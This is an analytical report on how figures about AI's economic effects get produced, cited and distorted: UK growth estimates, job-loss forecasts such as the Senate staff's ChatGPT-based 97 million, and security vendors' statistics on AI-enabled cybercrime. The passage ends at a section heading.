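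The two firms asked slightly different questions, because AI can halve the time a task takes without being able to do all of it. That probably explains some of the gap. But a minister who had read both estimates in the summer of 2023 would have had good reason to ask why one was about 13 times the other.

Large forecasts for 2030 also predate generative AI, the technology now used to support them. In 2017 the consultancy PwC published *Sizing the Prize*, which estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, making it up to 14% larger. Of that, $9.1 trillion would come from people buying more as AI made products better and more varied, and $6.6 trillion from higher productivity. Public First's £400 billion is also about 14% of the output that the British government expects in 2030. PwC made its forecast five years before ChatGPT appeared, and Public First made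 its own a few months afterwards. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the large numbers don't depend on generative AI.

### Almost two years in official use

In *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), Google announced a report it had commissioned from Public First and wrote that AI could create more than £400 billion in value "under the right conditions". The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, repeated the figure without that condition. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan for ministers, who accepted all 50 of its recommendations. A footnote credited Public First and gave the report's title, which includes Google's name, but did not mention that Google had commissioned it.

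The UK government's own announcement that day, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), used a different number. It cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, and valued this at "up to an average £47 billion" each year over a decade. In 2024, 1.5% of British output was about £39 billion, and that amount would rise as the economy grew, so the £47 billion appears to be the amount by which the benefit would increase every year. If so, the gain by 2030 would be above £200 billion. Journalists who read both documents could choose between two official figures, one roughly twice the other, with no explanation of how they were related.

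The figure that spread was £400 billion. Skills England, the government agency for training, put it in the headline of a press release, *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, and in the introduction to the accompanying report, *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025). The agency's chair then used it in an official blog post, *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026).

| Date | Document | Wording | Source given |
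|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | UK government, Action Plan | "an additional £400 billion by 2030" | Public First, in a footnote |
| 29 October 2025 | Skills England, press release | "up to £400 billion by 2030" | The Action Plan |
| Updated 4 November 2025 | Skills England, report summary | "up to £400 billion by 2030" | The Action Plan and Public First |
| 28 January 2026 | Smith, blog post | "potential to add £400 billion" | None |

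Public First wrote "over £400 billion", but by October 2025 this had become "up to £400 billion", which changed a minimum into a maximum. The press release is also a clear case of citation laundering, because it attributes the number to the government's plan, which took it from a report for Google.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026) summarises WIRED magazine's November 2026 investigation of the figure. According to WIRED, ministers had had a lower estimate since at least November 2025, and Skills England was still publishing the £400 billion figure four months later.

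On 28 January 2026 the science department launched AI Skills Boost, a programme of free training courses, and published its lower range in an explanatory note. The chair of Skills England, which had assessed the courses, wrote a blog post about the programme on the same day and used £400 billion. The figure appeared again in *Supporting UK businesses and the workforce with AI adoption* (Smith, 2026), published in a business supplement. Nothing suggests that Smith knew about the lower range and ignored it. One part of government may not have told another about it.

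Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, asked ministers in January 2025 where the number came from and got no response. Ministers gave the source only after Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on AI, tabled a written question in October 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 26 October that the figure came from a report "commissioned by Google and produced by Public First". He gave the government's more recent range as £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion, and called these estimates "hugely uncertain" (Spencer and Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

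Spencer had also asked the government to publish the analysis behind the £400 billion figure. Narayan answered that it was already public, but only the six bullet points were, not the calculation. Stan (2026) noted in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that the answer did not withdraw the old figure. The same news story opened by saying that the government "now expects" AI to add £55 billion to £140 billion, which left out Narayan's hedge that it "could".

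### The government's lower estimate

The UK government's explanatory note, *AI Skills Boost* (2026), shows its calculations, so readers can check them. Officials took their growth rates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research body funded by mostly rich countries, which had estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over a decade. The middle scenario adds 0.97 points a year, which compounds to 10.1% after ten years. Officials assumed that adoption would grow by the same proportion each year, from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. On that assumption, adoption would be 19.2% in 2030, or 40.8% of its 2034 level.

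10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%

4.1% × £2,840 billion = about £117 billion.

The £2,840 billion is the output official forecasters expected for 2030, and Narayan's £120 billion comes from the £117 billion. Even if the whole ten-year gain arrived four years early, the middle scenario would yield only about £287 billion in 2030 and the fastest about £383 billion. To gain £400 billion by 2030, Britain would have to fit more than ten years of growth under the OECD's fastest scenario into six years.

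The lower estimate also has problems. If adoption rose in a straight line instead of accelerating, the central figure would be about £184 billion, well above the top of the official range. The formula also counts the 5% of adoption that already existed in 2024 as a future gain, although it had presumably already affected output that year. This is an error, or at least a generous choice. Subtracting existing adoption, as BCG does, lowers the £117 billion to about £97 billion. The published range reflects three scenarios for adoption and software but leaves out uncertainty about the calculation itself.

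A more basic problem is that officials assumed AI's abilities would not improve significantly. A year earlier, the Action Plan had predicted that AI would be "a dominant factor in economic performance" by 2029 if progress continued at its recent pace. The government thus estimated what its policy might be worth without counting the possible progress it had used to argue for that policy.

### What a commission can change

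Public First states that Google supplied no data for the report and does not endorse its estimates. But Google's UK head wrote the foreword, which presents the £400 billion as "an untapped potential that can benefit everyone". The report also lists what Google wanted from the government, including a national skills service, more public money for research, and a rule that regulators assess their effect on innovation. Google later cited the figure in its own policy paper, *UK AI Opportunity Agenda*. The Skills England press release of October 2025 quoted Google's director of public policy welcoming the agency's work, and Google was among the companies providing the training.

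WIRED reported no finding of bias, and Public First told the magazine that all its research was independent and that the assumptions were its own. The clearest evidence against the figure is that its method cannot be reproduced and that the firm has since lowered its estimate for 2030.

A sponsor can still shape what the public hears without altering any results, because it chooses the question and decides what to publicise. Google asked about AI's potential, and a study of potential will nearly always produce a larger number than a study of what is likely. In another Google report, *Google's Impact in the EU27 2023* (Murphy, 2023), Public First produced an estimate of €1.2 trillion for the European Union. It also produced one of £550 billion for Britain by 2035, in a report that Microsoft commissioned and promoted in *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*. A company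 that sells AI would have little reason to hold a press launch for a disappointing forecast. If such forecasts go unpublished, selection bias will make the published ones too high on average, even when every consultant is honest.

KPMG advises companies on technology, and one of its executives promised "huge" benefits from generative AI in the press release that announced the £31 billion forecast.

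### Acemoglu's much smaller number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same kind of multiplication in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and found a very modest gain. About 20% of work in the American economy was exposed to AI, and Acemoglu estimated that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. In two trials, one on writing and one on customer support, AI had saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the cost of such work, so the saving in total costs was about 14.4%.

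4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This figure is the rise in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and equipment) over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07% a year. BCG's scenarios, converted to the same measure, give roughly 1.7% to 4.6% over ten years.

Public First had also cited trials of writing and customer support as signs of what AI could do, so the optimists and the best-known sceptic were looking at much the same experiments. They differed mainly over how much of the economy those results would apply to, and how soon. Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much the forecasts depend on those two assumptions.

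| Assumption | Share of work | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| KPMG's share of tasks | 2.5% | 14.4% | 0.36% |
| Saving twice as large | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| AI used for all exposed work | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All exposed work and twice the saving | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% |

Advances in AI have made several of these inputs out of date. The exposure estimate reflects what people thought GPT-4, released in March 2023, could help with. The savings estimates come from trials of chatbots from that period or earlier, which answered questions and drafted text. In *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (The New Daily, September 2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, described models that solve mathematical problems and predict better than expert human forecasters. He also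 knew programmers with decades of experience who considered an ordinary commercial model a better coder than themselves. KPMG's 2023 estimate that AI could do 26% of a programmer's tasks looks just as dated.

The 23% figure is harder to update because it came from research on computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, and depends on prices as well as abilities. Browne mentions firms that found AI's costs exceeded its benefits once introductory discounts ended. So although AI can do a much larger share of work than it could in 2024, the share that is profitable to automate may have risen much less.

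Every version of the multiplication also leaves out the benefits of faster research. If AI speeds up research, it can lead to new products and methods that raise output in jobs where AI isn't used. KPMG's chief economist made this point in 2023, when it was largely speculative. It may now be the strongest reason to think that 0.66% is too low.

### Australia's official estimates

Australian officials have estimated smaller gains from AI than British officials have. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, estimated in what it called a "back of the envelope" calculation that AI could make the economy between A$26 billion and A$116 billion larger in ten years' time. That is between 1% and 4.3% of Australia's current output of A$2.7 trillion. The British government's middle scenario is a gain of 10.1% over a similar period, more than twice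 the top of the Australian range.

The Australian Treasury's Intergenerational Report of September 2026, which looks decades ahead, mentioned AI 478 times, by Browne's count. But the Treasury expected productivity to grow by an average of 1.2% a year, the same rate as ten years earlier, with only part of that growth coming from AI.

Browne thinks the rhetoric about AI and the 1.2% growth figure cannot both be right. Growth of 1.2% is absurdly low if machines are about to match human experts, and if that figure is realistic, AI will have failed by its makers' own standards. This is a good objection to the rhetoric, and it applies to Britain too, but the two are easier to reconcile than Browne suggests. AI could contribute sizeably to growth without raising the overall rate if other sources of growth are fading. Companies can also be slow to use a technology that is improving quickly, and Browne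 acknowledges that even very capable models have so far had little visible effect on employment or the wider economy.

### The forecasters' defence

Public First also attributes the change in its forecast to slow adoption. Jonathan Dupont, head of economics at the firm, which now calls itself PF Global, told WIRED that the government's figures are based on much slower adoption than looked possible in 2023. The firm has not changed its view of what AI could eventually do, but its central estimate for 2030 is now "much closer to the Government's number", and it expects faster growth to follow in the next few years.

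That is how a forecaster should behave, and it supports the argument that people should judge these reports as statements of what follows from certain assumptions. BCG's methodology is strong by that standard. Public First's is weaker because it left out the assumption about adoption that the firm now blames for the difference. Press releases tend to give either report's number without the assumptions, which remain in the appendix.

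Forecasters can also argue that governments need some figure. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on training or computing has to estimate the return, and refusing to give a number would only hide the guess. In the same note on AI Skills Boost, for example, officials assumed that training would make each worker 1% more productive, multiplied this by 10 million workers producing about £77,000 each, and got a little over £7.5 billion a year. The 1% is a guess, but readers can see it and replace it with their own. But the need for a figure does not explain why the government chose £400 billion when, on the day it published the Action Plan, it also had an estimate based on the IMF's work.

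The forecasters' best argument is that low forecasts can be just as wrong as high ones. Someone who planned for the future of programming around KPMG's 26% figure would have been badly unprepared by 2026. A government that took Acemoglu's 0.66% figure as settled might have put off decisions about training, electricity supply or safety that it needed to make earlier. Low forecasts tend to escape scrutiny because they sound responsible, but they depend on the same few inputs as high ones and go out of date in the same way.

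Sumedha Deshmukh of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told WIRED that the government should test the numbers it is given, pay for independent research and measure whether the promised gains arrive. Measuring the gains would help most with the £120 billion forecast, which includes a path for adoption as well as a total, so it can be checked before 2030. In its middle scenario, adoption reaches about 8% in 2026 and passes 12% in 2028.

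## Estimates of jobs lost to AI

Most estimates of how many jobs AI will remove, like BCG's growth forecast, start from exposure, the share of tasks AI could do or speed up. Estimating job losses from exposure also requires assumptions about cost, adoption and demand, which the best-known estimates leave out. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee asked an AI model which work tasks machines could take over, and concluded that nearly 100 million American jobs could disappear within ten years. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), gives the most extreme of the well-known estimates.

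### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Suppose a country has 10,000 home-energy advisers, who inspect houses and write two million reports a year on how to insulate them. AI can do the calculations and draft the text but cannot inspect the houses, so 40% of the work is exposed to AI. Concluding from this that 4,000 advisers will lose their jobs skips most of the steps between exposure and job loss.

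1. Technical feasibility: AI can do 40% of the work to an acceptable standard.
2. Cost: the software is worth paying for on three-quarters of that work, or 30% of the total.
3. Adoption: firms employing five-sixths of the advisers buy it, so it takes over 25% of the work.
4. New tasks: checking the drafts takes up 5% of the advisers' old hours, which reduces the saving to 20%.
5. Demand: reports become cheaper, so more homeowners may order one.

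Each report now needs 80% as much labour as before, and the number of advisers depends on how many reports people buy.

| Reports ordered a year | Advisers needed |
|---|---|
| 2 million (no change) | 8,000 |
| 2.5 million (up 25%) | 10,000 |
| 3 million (up 50%) | 12,000 |

With the same 40% exposure, employment could therefore fall, stay the same or rise. If every firm used AI for all the exposed work and demand stayed flat, 6,000 advisers would remain. Even if the number rose to 12,000, there could be fewer jobs for trainees, because firms might give the software to experienced advisers and stop hiring trainees to draft the reports.

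### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47% of American employment was at risk from computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first "subjectively hand-labelled 70 occupations" (quoted in emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4*, 2017), giving each a 1 if they thought it automatable and a 0 if not.

A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier then estimated how those labels related to the abilities each occupation requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. From this, it gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

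The researchers also tested the program on 100 random splits of the labelled occupations, according to slides by Osborne. Such a test can show that the program reproduces the experts' opinions, but not that the experts were right, since they could all be wrong in the same direction. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the program gave restaurant servers a 94% probability of being automatable, although the experts had labelled them not automatable. It also criticizes the choice of the 70 occupations, which were the ones the experts felt most confident about.

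Frey and Osborne asked whether computers could do existing jobs, and they set no date. They wrote that they did not attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. American employment has grown since 2013, which counts against the popular reading of the 47% as a forecast of job losses but does not refute the paper.

Even critics in policy institutes have adopted the popular reading of these figures as job losses. American Action Forum describes the 94% as the chance of the server's job "going away". At the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (Rinehart, 2025) treats the 47% as an estimate of job losses. Rinehart's main point about the figure, that a small change of method reduced such estimates from 47% to 9%, is still a good one. The lower figure comes from looking at the tasks individual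 workers do rather than giving everyone in an occupation the same score.

### Goldman Sachs's 300 million jobs

In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs examined 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET, the American database of job tasks that Public First also used, and classed 13 as exposed to generative AI. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and that it could not automate jobs people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On those assumptions AI could do a quarter of all work in the United States. After adjusting for other countries' industries, they put the global share at 18%, which they expressed as the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

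The estimate counts the "equivalent" of full-time jobs. If AI could take over a quarter of the work of each of four people, that counts as one exposed job, although all four may stay employed. Hatzius and colleagues wrote that most jobs were "more likely to be complemented rather than substituted by AI". To illustrate this, they assumed that AI would replace a job only if at least half of its weighted tasks were exposed. Under that assumption, AI would replace 7% of American jobs (about 12 million in a workforce of 170 million), assist with 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The cut-off at half is arbitrary, as they acknowledged by calling it an illustration.

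Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* states that AI "could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation", and that not all the automated work will lead to layoffs. When the Senate staff cited the figure, they wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted a worldwide "loss". They began their quotation at "300 million", omitting the preceding words, "could expose the equivalent of", which contradict their claim.

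One of the Senate report's critics repeated the misquotation, which made the bank's forecast more alarming. *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that the bank forecast a "loss of 300 million jobs" and argues that this is small, at less than 10% of the world's jobs over ten years. It then dismisses the expected productivity gain as an "anemic 1.5 percent over ten years", which is about a tenth of the bank's figure. Hatzius and colleagues had estimated just under 1.5 percentage points of extra growth every year in the United States, which compounds to roughly 15% over a decade.

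ITIF puts 300 million jobs at less than 10% of the world's total, but the original estimate puts them at 18%. The difference may arise because the economists left out some countries or counted part-time jobs as fractions. People who quote the 300 million rarely mention the 18%.

### The Iceberg Index

Late in 2025, newspapers reported that AI could already replace nearly 12% of American workers. The number came from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya et al., 2025), a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and others. *The Iceberg Index* matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills used in 923 occupations, and counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to perform the relevant tasks. It then weighted the skills by importance and by the wages of the people who use them, and found that AI could technically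 perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion.

The figure is a share of pay, so a highly paid analyst counts for more than a cashier. It is also an upper limit, because the index counts a skill after one demonstration in one setting. Chopra and colleagues wrote that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects", and compared it to a map of earthquake zones, which identifies places at risk without predicting when an earthquake will happen.

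MIT's Iceberg Index estimates that work worth 11.7% of US wages is exposed to AI, but headlines presented the figure as a share of workers or jobs that AI could replace. Fortune's *MIT report AI can already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce* (2025) does this in its title, although the article explains that the index does not forecast layoffs. TechRadar's *More job cuts on the way?* also put "12% of total US jobs market" in its headline and left MIT's warning until further down. The name "Iceberg" contrasts the 2.2% of wages in computing and technology, where AI adoption is already visible, with the much larger share elsewhere. It wrongly suggests that adoption elsewhere has already happened out of sight, when firms may never adopt AI for much of the 11.7%.

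State governments have also used the index. According to TechRadar, Tennessee cited it in an official workforce plan and Utah was preparing to do something similar. Neither state was fully independent of the project. Utah's AI policy office employs two of the paper's co-authors, and a meeting agenda from the Tennessee AI Advisory Council (2025) lists another, Prasanna Balaprakash of Oak Ridge, as a member. It is sensible for researchers to work with the officials who will use their results, but anyone who cites Tennessee's plan as a second source for the 11.7% will be citing the same project twice.

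### How the Senate staff used ChatGPT

Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior member on the Democratic side of the HELP Committee, asked the staff to study how AI could affect workers. They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate whether AI and machines could automate each one within ten years. The four possible ratings were not at all, with a human in the loop, partly, and fully.

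The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023, and added up the results to get 97 million.

ChatGPT thus supplied every judgement about what machines would be able to do, and the staff decided how to convert those judgements into an estimate of lost jobs. Asking a language model to rate tasks has precedents, including OpenAI research that the staff cite. The conversion is harder to defend, because the staff did not publish the score for each of the four answers or the rule that turned scores into displaced workers, and their description includes nothing about cost, adoption, new tasks or demand. The subtitle of *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* (Pethokoukis, 2025) accuses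 the staff of confusing "automation with annihilation".

The omitted steps could greatly change the estimate. Suppose the scores do represent work that AI and robots could do. If firms found it worth automating three-quarters of that work, and two-thirds of them had done so within ten years, the estimate would fall from 97 million to about 48 million before accounting for any growth in demand, which would still be a severe shock.

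The staff's result also differs sharply from Goldman Sachs's, especially for physical work.

| Occupation in the Senate report | Jobs replaced, Senate staff | Work exposed in the wider occupational group, Hatzius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 12% |
| Hand labourers and freight movers | 81% | 11% |
| Janitors and cleaners | 61% | 1% |
| General office clerks | 66% | 46% |

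Much of the gap arises because Hatzius and colleagues considered generative AI and ruled out most physical jobs, whereas the staff asked about every kind of automation, including robots. Physical jobs such as serving fast food, moving freight, cleaning and driving lorries account for nearly half of the losses in the 20 worst-affected occupations. The 97 million figure is therefore largely a forecast about robots, and the only evidence for that forecast is a language model's output.

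### The staff's defence and the press release

The staff anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represented "one potential future" in which companies pushed ahead aggressively. They also said they had used ChatGPT, and the first news story, Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025), called the work a "ChatGPT-based analysis".

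The figure is therefore a scenario. The staff were entitled to publish one if they stated its assumptions, but the report omits the most important one, the rule for converting task scores into lost workers. The staff also put the number in the report's title without any of the hedges.

Accounts of the report weakened its hedges further. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, mentions the "ChatGPT-based model" but omits the admission that nobody knows what will happen. *AI Automation Threatens Decades of Workforce Stability* (2025), in the trade publication GlobeSt, first attributes the report correctly to the minority staff but later refers to "the committee's analysis", although the committee's Republican majority had no part in it. Sanders called the figure a finding and added, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate",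 in a statement reproduced in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025).

The report contains better evidence than its headline number. JPMorgan Chase told investors it expected its operations headcount to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew. This is an employer's forecast about its own staff, and readers can check it in 2030. Other company statements are weaker than the summary makes them look. The summary quotes UnitedHealth, an insurer, as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls". A table later in the report gives the rest of the sentence, "to the best resource". The full sentence describes software that routes calls, which may not replace the people who answer them.

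Some of the sharpest critics share the staff's concern for workers. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, Muldowney (2025) supports several of the report's proposals, including a 32-hour working week, but objects that the staff consulted a chatbot and quoted technology executives without interviewing any workers who faced displacement. The merits of a shorter working week do not depend on the size of the estimate.

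Some critics of the estimate made a poor comparison with normal job turnover. Rinehart notes that 4 to 6 million American jobs end in a typical month, or 480 to 720 million over a decade, so 100 million would be at most about a fifth of normal turnover. But in most normal turnover, the employer fills the job again or the worker finds similar work elsewhere. The Senate staff were describing jobs that nobody would fill. Losing 97 million of them would remove more than half of the positions in a workforce of 170 million.

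### What employment data show so far

By late 2026 researchers could compare these forecasts with several years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The data show no collapse in total employment, but there are signs of trouble for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen provide the strongest American evidence in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The comparable gap was 13% in their earlier work, which used payroll records covering millions of workers.

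A gap of this kind does not mean that 19% of young people's jobs were lost. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others, and 100 then move from the first group to the second. Employment in the exposed group is now 18% lower than in the other group (900 against 1,100), but everyone still has a job. The title of the 2026 paper makes a similar distinction by reporting a gap for the young but no widespread displacement.

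Casilli's *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* criticised the team's earlier study for treating jobs as bundles of tasks. Casilli also pointed out that Erik Brynjolfsson runs Workhelix, which sells companies a task-based way of measuring AI's impact. The objection to the method has some force when researchers predict job losses from tasks alone, but less against this study, which used tasks to sort occupations into groups and then measured employment in each group.

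*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) examined hiring in France since late 2022. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, but the central bank found no discernible fall in total employment. The two results are compatible because employers can cut hiring for some time before headcount drops noticeably.

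A Statistics Canada study, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, and youth hiring had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If hiring falls regardless of exposure, something other than AI, such as a weak economy, probably explains much of the decline. The three studies cover different countries and do not all measure the same thing, so the Canadian result does not disprove the American one.

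Other figures are more reassuring. In July 2026 Semafor cited a study by Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses. The study found that firms increased their workforces by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy new software, which would be selection bias, so we can't conclude from the 10.2% alone that AI created any of the jobs. Fortune mentions research from MIT's business school that found no broad net job losses from AI between 2010 and 2023. Almost all of that period came before companies used generative AI.

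### Weak forecasts and possible job losses

None of these results supports the estimate of 97 million, but the flaws in that estimate do not show that jobs are safe. Steidler draws that conclusion in *Senator Sanders’ Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs*, arguing that there is "no real-world evidence" for the senator's warning and that earlier predictions of losses have not come true. It is fair to say that there is no such evidence for the 97 million figure, but saying the same of job losses in general goes too far, given the American and French findings on young workers and JPMorgan's own plans.

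Like Acemoglu's inputs, Goldman Sachs's cutoff at level 4 of the 7-level difficulty scale is now out of date. A new study using the same method would probably find that much more work is exposed to AI, but it still would not show how many jobs firms would cut.

Forecasts with dates are easier to test. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. If unemployment stays below 10% through May 2030, that scenario will not have happened, although Amodei said only that it "could". The Senate figure will be harder to check, even in 2035, because the staff never explained how to distinguish jobs that AI replaced from jobs lost for other reasons.

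By July 2026, Sanders was more cautious, telling Semafor that "nobody can tell you for sure" while arguing that people should still take warnings of many millions of losses seriously. That month, experts told a HELP subcommittee that AI might do more to change people's tasks than to cause mass unemployment, according to an article posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, were seeking better federal data on how workplaces use AI and which occupations it affects most.

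## Security vendors' figures on AI-enabled attacks and fraud

Statistics about AI and crime mostly describe past events, which could in principle be counted, but many victims keep quiet, and an investigator who finds a fraudulent email can rarely tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Much of the available data comes from companies that sell protection against these crimes. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at a security company, Safe Security. MIT Sloan took the paper offline about six months later, after critics examined how the authors had reached the figure.

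### What security companies see and publish

A security company learns about attacks mainly from its own customers, which are organisations that can afford its services. It publishes reports on some of those attacks, often the ones that show off its skill or worry potential buyers. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 700 threat reports from 2009 to 2019, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, meaning groups such as activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 made such a threat their main subject.

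Some independent centres (such as the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, directed by Ronald Deibert) exist to investigate spying on civil society, so their reports were bound to cover it more. The comparison still shows that people who relied on commercial reports would have seen very little of a threat that other investigators kept finding. It cannot show what share of all attacks hit civil society, because nobody has a full list of attacks. Counts of AI-enabled attacks can suffer from the same selection bias as the commercial reports. For example, a company that sells a deepfake detector will attract customers who already suspect they have a deepfake problem.

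Even a simple count of ransomware attacks is incomplete. One common source is "leak sites", where gangs post data stolen from victims who refuse to pay. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and foreign partners, warns that these sites show only some victims and are an unreliable guide to when attacks happened. By early 2023 one gang, LockBit, had listed 1,653 alleged victims worldwide on its leak sites, but the FBI put LockBit's attacks in the United States alone at about 1,700.

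### How one survey answer can add $5 billion

Surveys ought to avoid this problem, because they can reach people who are not a security company's customers. But Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) that surveys are a very poor way to measure losses. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime, then scale up the answers to 200 million adults. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so if one of them falsely reports losing $25,000, the estimate rises by:

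$25,000 × 200,000 = $5 billion.

A single exaggerated answer can distort a survey of cybercrime losses, because a reported loss has no upper limit and nobody can report a loss below zero to offset it. In an opinion poll of 1,000 people, one false answer changes the result by only a tenth of a percentage point. "Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys" compares the problem to surveys in which men report more female partners, on average, than women report male ones. With equal numbers of men and women the two averages should match, and a few men who exaggerate wildly can account for much of the gap.

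Researchers can throw out implausible answers, but then the estimate depends on which ones they throw out. Florêncio and Herley noted that two respondents to a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of identity theft gave answers that would have added $37 billion to the estimate, more than all the other respondents' answers combined.

Genuine losses also distort estimates. A few victims lose enormous sums, so most samples miss them and produce an estimate that is too low, while a sample that includes one produces an estimate that is far too high.

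Other surveys measure only what people fear. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. This result is useful to a company that wants to know what worries its buyers, but it can't show how many attacks involved AI. Some respondents had presumably picked up the worry from vendors' reports.

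### Large percentage rises from small numbers

If a bank's staff find one deepfake among a year's identity checks and eight the following year, the number found has risen by 700%. Suppose forged paper documents rise from 10,000 to 11,000 over the same period, or 10%. The bank then has seven more deepfakes and 1,000 more forged documents to deal with, but only the rise in deepfakes is likely to make a headline. If the bank bought a deepfake detector between the two years, the extra seven may be cases that its staff would previously have missed.

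Citing a figure can also change its meaning. Siegel and colleagues wrote that AI-generated phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, had increased by more than 1,000% since 2022. Their source was a press release from SlashNext, a company that sold email security. SlashNext had reported a 1,265% increase in phishing emails of every kind since the launch of ChatGPT. Using the launch as a starting date does not show that AI wrote the emails.

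### The trillion-dollar precedent

The best-known vendor figure on cybercrime predates ChatGPT by more than a decade. In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that data theft and other cybercrime had cost businesses worldwide more than $1 trillion the year before. It made the announcement with *Unsecured Economies*, a report based on a survey of more than 800 technology executives. The executives' estimates for their own companies added up to $4.6 billion in lost intellectual property and about $600 million in repairs. McAfee's global figure was nearly 200 times those two amounts combined.

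Peter Maass and Megha Rajagopalan of the news organisation ProPublica investigated the number in *Does Cybercrime Really Cost $1 Trillion?* (2012) and found that it appeared in McAfee's press release but not in the report. Academics who had contributed to the report were dismayed. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, called the intellectual quality of the figure "below abysmal" and said he would have objected if he had known about it.

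President Obama used the $1 trillion figure in a speech on cybersecurity in May 2009, prefaced only by "it's been estimated". In 2012 General Keith Alexander, the head of the National Security Agency, cited McAfee for $1 trillion spent globally on "remediation", or repairing the damage. But most of the losses in the survey behind the figure were the value of stolen information, and repairs made up little more than a tenth.

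McAfee then paid for a more careful study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In 2013 CSIS gave a range of $300 billion to $1 trillion, so the original figure, which had been the minimum in 2009, was now the maximum.

### The arithmetic behind the 80% ransomware figure

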